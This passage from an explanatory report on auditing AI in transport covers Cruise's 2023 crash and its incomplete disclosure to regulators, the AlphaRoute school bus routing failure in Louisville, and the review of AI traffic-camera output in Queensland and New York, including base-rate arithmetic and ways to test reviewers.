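The Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and later cut its workforce by 24 per cent.

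The fines came later and were small by comparison:

- The state utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) explains as the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000, according to a ruling by the California Public Utilities Commission.
- Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million for the two incomplete reports. It also added details to four reports on other crashes.
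- Cruise agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000 in November 2024, as U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced. It can avoid prosecution if it keeps to the agreement for three years.

Together these come to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that Cruise paid the pedestrian, according to SFist (2024).

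### What an auditor examines

The central document in an audit of an ADS is the safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a broad claim, divides it into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. A safety case for pulling over after a collision might claim that the car moves only when moving is safer than staying put. That would depend on at least three narrower claims:

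- The ADS can tell where the impact was.
- It can tell whether the car is already in an acceptable place.
- It can tell that nobody is under the car.

The San Francisco crash contradicted all three claims. An auditor would ask what tests support each one and would also look for claims that nobody has written down. Engineers can easily overlook the need to check under the car if they picture a collision ending with the pedestrian lying clear of it.

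On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until its cars could better detect people underneath them. The chief executive and chief operating officer refused, citing the cars' overall driving and safety record, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". It was the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. But if such injuries happen at random, one in five million miles is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true rate of about one per million. More importantly, the average doesn't show what a car would do the next time somebody was underneath it.

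UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It requires assessment by competent people who are independent of the product's developers. Independence matters here because the people who wrote the pull-over rule would probably have found its assumptions reasonable.

Auditors also compare event logs with video and with other logs. Cruise's ADS registered a side impact, while the cameras showed the woman in front of the car. Koopman estimated that the left front wheel spun at perhaps 20 miles an hour during the dragging, although the car never exceeded 7.7. A program could flag either mismatch, but a person would have to work out what it meant.

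Time stamps can rule out an explanation. Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise staff prepared to say that the car pulled over because remote assistance had classed the crash as a minor collision, for which pulling over was a permitted response. But the car had moved off 1.83 seconds after the impact, and Cruise later told the Department of Motor Vehicles that remote assistance gave its input only after the final stop, so the classification could not have caused the movement.

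Auditors of staff procedures need to find out what people do under pressure as well as read the manual. Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents, but at least one employee said that staff had abandoned it that night because it was "too manually intensive". Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had called the emergency services, and a bystander called them instead. He recommends that remote assistants and the incident team follow a script for hand-offs, log what they pass on and practise regularly. An auditor could test the hand-offs by showing a remote assistant a simulated injury and timing how long the news takes to reach the person who writes to the regulator.

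Evidence in a safety case also goes out of date when the software changes. Waymo's school bus fault came with a new release. After each update, an auditor needs to know which claims depend on tests of the old version and whether anyone has repeated those tests. NHTSA required Cruise to summarise every material software update at 90-day intervals for at least two years. It also wanted mileage by postal district, known traffic violations (whether or not the police had issued a citation), and the safety thresholds at which Cruise would expand or reduce its service. Outsiders lacked much of this information when they tried to interpret Tesla's crash rate.

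### An audit that Waymo passed

In 2025, TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and its safety case programme. Waymo (2025) announced that November that it was the first company in its field to complete independent audits of both. According to EVMagz, TÜV SÜD found that the safety case programme complied with the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice for assessing safety cases and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard on assurance. TÜV SÜD had already reviewed how Waymo works with the emergency services, and Waymo (2024) described that programme as the industry's first to receive such validation.

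A month after the announcement, the San Francisco power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistants and its hotline for the emergency services. In January, an assistant gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus.

These failures do not prove that TÜV SÜD made a mistake, because a company can have suitable procedures and trained staff and still have too few people on duty when a substation fire causes a surge in requests. But the audits did not show that Waymo's remote assistance would cope with an emergency. Compliance with a best practice is more informative when the practice is more demanding, and an auditor can test how a company handles a surge in requests by simulating one.

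### The skills an auditor needs

The International Transport Forum's profile of the AI auditor combines data science, mathematics, compliance and transport knowledge. The Cruise case supports most of this profile, though not quite in the order one might expect.

At 3:45 am, the director of systems integrity reconstructed the car's movement from technical data. The contractor in the street had already reached much the same conclusion from a trail of blood, and the remote assistants had heard the bumps. Mathematical analysis was the slowest way to discover the dragging, but it was necessary to explain it, because nobody could have inferred the false side impact or the mislabelled map from the evidence in the street.

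Cruise's staff knew less about compliance. Some thought NHTSA's form covered only the collision itself, though it explicitly called for post-crash details. Luu, an engineer who published a commentary on the Quinn Emanuel report, considers the behaviour the report condemns normal for technology companies, and probably more open than at most of them. If so, an auditor who had worked only in software might have seen nothing wrong with showing a video without explaining it. Someone from aviation or the railways would more likely have expected a full account of any accident with injuries.

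An auditor who knows transport can apply a simpler test by asking whether a competent driver would have done the same thing. A driver who has just hit somebody gets out and looks, so an auditor who knew that would have questioned the pull-over rule before any crash happened.

The profile does not guarantee that a finding will reach someone who can act on it. The Forum stresses communication and critical thinking, but as basic skills for transport workers in general. An auditor particularly needs them, and also needs authority. The director of systems integrity found the discrepancy, posted it and raised it at a meeting, and then presented the video to regulators without pointing it out. Quinn Emanuel thinks that senior lawyers and government affairs staff should have taken responsibility for disclosure instead of relying on an engineer. That is a fair criticism of Cruise's management, but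 dividing the work that way adds another hand-off. It would be safer if whoever finds such a discrepancy also had to confirm that the report to the regulator includes it.

### When the audited company pays

Cruise and General Motors were Quinn Emanuel's clients, and Cruise hired Exponent. People often object that such arrangements reassure the public more than they reveal, and these two reports partly support that objection. Quinn Emanuel did not interview regulators or assess the safety of the cars. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and did not review the company's safety systems or culture. Neither firm therefore addressed Koopman's view that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early, although a person in the car could have prevented the dragging. He recommends assuming that both reports present the most favourable picture possible.

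Exponent's executive summary, for example, states that the car might not have been able to avoid the woman even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. But according to a calculation later in the report, braking 0.78 seconds before the car hit her would have been early enough. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did, so the ADS had about two seconds more than it needed. The discrepancy may be due to carelessness, because the summary and the main text also differ by 1.7 seconds on when the Nissan braked, and that difference benefits nobody. Even so, an official who read only the summary would have got too favorable an impression of the ADS.

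The two investigations of Cruise's intentions also reached different conclusions. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. This suggests that prosecutors judged the same events more severely than the lawyers Cruise was paying. It does not show that the law firm was wrong, because a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial.

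The reply is that an outsider would have learned far less. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people and reported much that embarrassed its clients, including a second-hand account of an employee saying "we dodged a bullet" after the meeting with the Department of Motor Vehicles. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California counted the investigation and its publication in Cruise's favour. Koopman's critique draws largely on the two reports, which contain enough detail for a reader to disagree with their conclusions.

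That is a good defence of these reports but a weaker defence of paid audits in general. Cruise had already lost its permits, and a judge had ordered it to submit Quinn Emanuel's report with its settlement proposal. A company that commissions a routine audit is under no such pressure and can publish a favourable conclusion without the evidence behind it.

Who pays for an audit therefore seems to matter less than who sets its scope and who sees its findings. California's utilities commission rejected calls for an independent investigation of the crash, according to SFist. That left the company's choice of scope largely in place. Even if the company pays, a regulator could set the scope, require publication of everything except genuine trade secrets, and receive the findings at the same time as the company's managers.

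## Checking what AI produces: school bus routes and traffic cameras

Like Cruise, the school district in Louisville, Kentucky, paid for the investigation of its own failure. On 9 August 2023, the first day of term, Jefferson County Public Schools introduced bus routes that the consulting company AlphaRoute had planned with its software. Some children waited hours for a bus, and the last riders got off at 9:58 pm, according to WDRB. The district then cancelled six days of classes (Blad, 2023, *A District's Bus 'Disaster' Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage*).

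People drove all the buses. The AI finished its work weeks before any child boarded a bus, so the district had far more time to find mistakes than a safety driver has when a vehicle fails to detect a cyclist.

### Fewer buses, more runs

The district had about 93,000 pupils and planned buses for roughly 65,000 of them, but it did not have enough drivers. According to PBS, some drivers had to make double or triple runs in the previous school year, and thousands of children missed lessons. AlphaRoute offered a solution that used what Fortune (2023) describes as mathematical models and machine learning.

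The district finished the 2022–23 school year with 731 routes. AlphaRoute's July 2023 plan needed 567 buses. Since November 2022, staff had expected to have about 550 drivers, although a district spokesman's figures in Government Technology (2023) imply about 600. The route and bus numbers, and most of what is known about the planning, come from *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, the review the district commissioned from Prismatic Services.

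The plan staggered school start times, mainly at 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40, so that one bus could serve several schools and fewer buses would be needed. Most buses had to make three runs each morning instead of the usual two. AlphaRoute also stopped matching morning and afternoon runs, so a child might go home on a different bus with a different driver.

AlphaRoute had asked the district what the software should assume. Some of the district's answers had question marks, and AlphaRoute then recorded tighter figures.

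| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each child | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the morning bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before the afternoon bell | Ideally 15–20 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Longest ride | 60 minutes in the past, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

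The plan had 33,363 stops a day, or about 29 per bus each morning. Cutting 30 seconds from each stop takes 15 minutes off a bus's scheduled morning, and cutting five seconds for each of about 90 children takes off another seven. The plan left five minutes to spare. If the district's guesses were right, a bus with three runs would reach its first school about seven minutes behind schedule, its second 15 minutes behind and its third 22.

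The delays on 9 August followed this pattern. GPS records show that 45 per cent of arrivals were late at schools starting at 7:40, 74 per cent at those starting at 8:40 and 82 per cent at those starting at 9:40. This doesn't prove the settings caused the delays, because drivers new to their routes would also have fallen further behind with each run. But Superintendent Marty Pollio acknowledged that the plan had not left buses enough time between stops, according to an Associated Press story carried by infonews.ca.

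### What a checker could have caught

Prismatic Services found many faults in the routes that AlphaRoute delivered. The right-hand column of this table suggests how someone could have found each one before August.

| Fault in the plan | A check that would find it |
|---|---|
| Two schools were almost entirely missing | Count the stops for each school |
| About 1,500 children who had kept their places at their old schools had no stop | Compare the list of eligible children with the list of stops |
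| One bus had to collect children from several schools that finished at the same time | Sort the timetable by bus |
| Children had to cross a multi-lane road with no crossing | Ask a driver who knows the road |
| Directions sent buses into Indiana and back | Drive the route |
| A stop was half a mile from the day-care centre it served | Ask the school |

The first three checks need only a spreadsheet, but the others need local knowledge. The district's transport staff had that knowledge, with more than 100 years of combined experience running school buses, but the leaders who worked with AlphaRoute largely excluded them. The transport director asked to join the planning months before the launch, and the leaders refused. Some staff told Prismatic that the department's specialists lacked experience or would not be objective.

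A test drive can settle whether a plan is possible without relying on drivers' opinions. Their objectivity is a reasonable concern, because drivers who face longer days have a motive to call a plan impossible. In WHAS11's *Union president for JCPS bus drivers 'fearful' for first day*, John Stovall of the drivers' union said that nobody would know how the plan worked "until you actually go out and drive the routes". After the failure, the reporters Clark and Hicks (2023) picked one bus schedule at random and spent a day trying to keep to it, which the district could have done in July.

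The district had plenty of warning. Stovall told WHAS11, in *'Going from one side of town to the other'*, that drivers had been sobbing as they practised the routes. In Prismatic's survey, 77 per cent of head teachers recalled having major concerns when they first saw the routes, and most of those with concerns had told someone. When one school pointed out that its buses would come more than an hour after lessons ended, the central office replied, in effect, "let's see what happens on the first day of school". Several days before term, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

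### Software, shortage or management

AlphaRoute disputes much of this. Its chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media (2024) that the company had built complete routes for every school and that fewer than 100 children lacked a morning or afternoon stop. He said AlphaRoute had delivered what it intended as the final plan in May, but the district then asked for another based on new data, which the district sent in mid-June. Tatia Prieto, Prismatic's founder, replied in Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024) that the May files were incomplete and meant only for reviewing stop locations.

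Hanlon also accused Prismatic of a conflict of interest because the firm advises school districts on bus routes. Prieto answered that her firm sells neither algorithms nor routing software and had disclosed its advisory work in its bid. The objection still has some merit, since several school board members soon wanted Prismatic to help plan the next year's routes.

The two companies disagree most about some 5,000 stops that district staff added after the July delivery. AlphaRoute blamed these stops for the delays, because staff had not always updated the travel times. Prismatic concluded that staff had to add at least some of them to correct AlphaRoute's omissions. Its estimates of the necessary additions total 5,018, almost exactly the number added. This match is less convincing because 3,000 of the estimated additions depend on the assumption that each of the 1,500 forgotten children needed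 a separate stop twice a day, and because neither AlphaRoute nor the district could explain in detail why staff had added the stops. Both companies could be partly right, since a necessary stop can still make the bus late if nobody allows time for it.

The driver shortage was real, but it probably did not make failure inevitable. Anne Arundel County in Maryland plans transport for a similar number of children, over a larger area, with 519 buses. Prismatic worked on that system too, so the comparison is not neutral, and the two districts differ in other ways. Louisville planned a place for every eligible child, but its drivers counted only about 51,000 riders in December 2023. Better counts might have allowed a less demanding timetable with the same number of drivers.

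The district's own decisions made the plan harder to carry out and to check. It introduced new start times, new routes and a wider choice of schools on the same day, after dropping an earlier idea of starting with a few schools. Staff had estimated that the wider choice alone would require 100 to 125 more routes. About half of that year's school choice applications arrived between May and August, when the routes should have been nearly finished. The main agreement with AlphaRoute for that year's work set no delivery date. The district also did not check references with Columbus, Ohio, which had returned to its old software mid-year because it could not adjust AlphaRoute's routes quickly enough.

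AlphaRoute's tight settings and the errors in its routes largely explain the late buses, but not why the district launched a plan that its own leaders expected to run late.

### From 208 million assessments to 114,000 fines

Queensland, in Australia, has people check its AI's output every day. Roadside cameras photograph drivers, and image-recognition software looks for people who are holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt properly. The state's transport department has used the system, made by the company Acusensus, since July 2021, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) traces what happens to the images:

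1. The AI assesses each image and filters out those unlikely to show an offence.
2. Software crops the remaining images to protect people's privacy, and the contractor's staff look at each one.
3. Two officials at the Queensland Revenue Office review every image that the contractor passes on, and decide whether to issue a fine.
4. A driver who receives a fine can contest it in court.

| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share that went on to the next stage |
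|---|---|---|
| AI assessments | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| Contractor's reviews | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Officials' reviews | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fines, including those later withdrawn | 114,000 | |

The AI makes the programme practical. If each assessment took a person ten seconds, 208.4 million assessments would take more than 300 people a full year, while 2.7 million would take four or five people.

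About 96 per cent of the contractor's reviews did not lead to a fine. That figure is not the AI's error rate, partly because the same photo can count as more than one assessment. The Audit Office also explains that the high number of human reviews allows more of the AI's results to be checked while its accuracy improves. Sending reviewers fewer images would save them time, but sending too few would let offenders go.

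The auditors approved of the programme's clear responsibilities, quarterly meetings with the contractor and weekly audits that compared the AI's results with human assessments. But the transport department had not carried out the full assessment of the system's ethical risks that a state policy had required since September 2024, so it could not know whether it had identified them all. It also had no central list of the AI systems it used. The department agreed to the auditors' recommendations.

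The Audit Office published how many images reached each stage, but not how many offences the AI or the reviewers missed. It also did not say whether the weekly audits include images that the AI had filtered out, which nobody else in the process sees. Similarly, the officials do not see images that the contractor's staff do not pass on.

Poor records can limit an audit. In Victoria, another Australian state, the auditor-general found inaccurate data and poor record-keeping, and could not determine whether similar cameras had improved road safety, according to Smy in *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit*.

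### Why most flagged images can be innocent

An accurate AI can still be wrong about most of the images it flags. In an invented example, 1,000 out of a million drivers are holding a phone. The AI flags 95 per cent of them (950 drivers) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others (9,990 drivers).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a phone | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Not holding a phone | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
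| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The AI is right about 99 per cent of all the drivers. But the chance that a flagged driver is holding a phone is only

950 ÷ 10,940 ≈ 8.7 per cent.

More than nine in ten flagged drivers are innocent, because even 1 per cent of innocent drivers far outnumber all the offenders. Statisticians call the share of offenders in the whole group the base rate. If one driver in ten were holding a phone, the same AI would flag 95,000 offenders and 9,000 innocent people, and 91 per cent of its flags would be correct.

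Someone who reviews the 10,940 flagged images can remove the innocent drivers but will never find the 50 offenders among the 989,060 images the AI did not flag. The reviewer also may not notice if the AI gets worse. If a software update reduced the share of offenders the AI flags from 95 per cent to 50, the reviewer would find 500 offences instead of 950. The number would also fall if drivers started behaving better, and the people who run the cameras would prefer that explanation.

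### Tickets for legally parked cars

In New York, human reviewers let through thousands of tickets that should not have gone out. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) uses cameras made by Hayden AI on its buses to catch drivers who block bus lanes and stops. In 2024 it expanded the programme to more routes. Rose (2025) reported in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* that about 800 tickets went out by mistake because of a "programming error". About 3,000 more reached drivers during what should have been a 60-day warning period without fines.

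Someone at the city's transport department is supposed to watch the video of every alleged violation before issuing a ticket. The department declined to tell Rose why its reviewers had missed the errors. Hayden AI said the errors were a configuration problem and had nothing to do with the AI.

If that is right, the videos may have looked convincing, because they would have shown a stationary car where the system had recorded one. To reject a ticket, the reviewer would have had to know that parking was legal there, or that fines on that route had not yet begun, and the video might not have shown either fact. A second or third reviewer with the same video and the same wrong settings would probably have approved the ticket too.

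Jalopnik's *New York City's $83 Million AI Bus Cameras Issued Nearly 3,800 Unwarranted* gives a city count of more than 293,000 vehicles caught that year, so the wrong tickets amounted to only about 1.3 per cent. But they were not spread evenly. George Han, who lives in Manhattan, received about a dozen for parking legally, including three in one day. He had little success in court and got apologies only after a television station reported the story. The MTA said it was cancelling the tickets and refunding payments.

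A transit district in California also wrongly sent $110 tickets to legally parked drivers and, like New York, said that staff reviewed the cases, according to Rutgers Center for Urban Policy Research's *Human review, responsibility should be the 'core feature' of AI solutions*.

### Looking for what the AI missed

The most direct way to find offences the AI missed is to have people examine a random sample of the images it did not flag. The sample must be large when misses are rare. In the invented example, one unflagged image in about 20,000 shows an offence, so a sample of 1,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of containing one. For a 95 per cent chance, the sample would need about 59,000 images, which would take one person 165 hours to check at ten seconds each. A state that issues 114,000 fines a year can afford to pay someone for those hours.

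Reviewers will probably find misses faster if they check extra images that the AI almost flagged. They still need some images chosen at random, because an AI that has never learned to recognise a phone on a driver's lap, for example, may not come close to flagging one. Police could also count phone users by eye at the roadside for an hour and compare their count with the camera's.

Route planning has the same blind spot. Someone who checks every bus route will not find a child who isn't on any of them. The checker has to start from a separate list, such as the school's register, and look for each child in the plan. In Louisville, this check would also have shown in July whether AlphaRoute had left out fewer than 100 children or more than 1,500.

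### Testing the reviewers

Managers can test human reviewers by mixing in cases whose correct answers they already know. If a reviewer finds 180 of 200 planted offences, their true detection rate is probably between about 86 and 94 per cent. Someone other than the reviewers has to keep the list of test cases and remove those cases before any fine goes out.

Each stage of review needs a different test. In Queensland, the contractor's staff pass on only about one in 20 of the images they review, so their most likely mistake is to overlook a real offence. To test for this, images of known offences should be mixed into their work without their knowledge. The officials fine the driver in about five out of six cases and may start approving nearly everything, a form of automation complacency, so their hidden test images should show innocent drivers.

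A useful test for a system like New York's would be to show reviewers a real video of a legally parked car with a false claim that the space was a bus stop. They would approve the ticket unless they also looked up the parking rules. A school district could delete one school from a copy of its bus plan and see whether anyone notices before the plan is due for approval.

### Trial runs and the power to stop

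Before launching new bus routes, a district can drive a random sample of them. If three in ten routes cannot keep to their timetable, a sample of ten has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Empty buses in July would still run faster than full ones in August, because no children board and there is no school traffic. Louisville could have partly corrected for this by timing stops on its existing routes in the spring, which would also have replaced the "60?" and "10?" with measurements.

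For 2024, the district had its own bus coordinators help rebuild the routes from scratch, and drivers tested them before term. The last drop-off on the test runs was at about 6:20 pm, compared with an average of 7 pm the year before, according to WDRB. WHAS11 (2024) reported that drivers also had an extra week to practise. But the district had also stopped providing buses for magnet schools, so better checking was not the only reason for the improvement.

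In New York, the MTA normally sends only warnings for the first 60 days on each new route, which gives it time to find such glitches before anyone has to pay. But the system also mistakenly sent fines during this period, so drivers discovered the errors when they were fined. Before switching on a new route, somebody should run a few test cases through the whole process and check the resulting letters.

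These checks help only if the people who find a problem can stop the launch. Louisville's transport staff could report faults and work through their weekends to fix them, but leaders who had already announced the plan decided whether to go ahead. Stopping is easier if everyone has agreed on a limit beforehand, such as not starting the routes if more than one in 20 test runs reaches a school after the bell. Postponing the first day by a week would have angered many parents, but the district lost six school days anyway.

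Stopping a camera is much less disruptive, because the authority can suspend fines at one location and leave the rest of the system running. Reviewers need the power to suspend fines themselves when a location suddenly produces far more tickets than usual or one driver keeps getting them for the same parking space. For example, someone could have gone to check the street after George Han's third ticket in a day.
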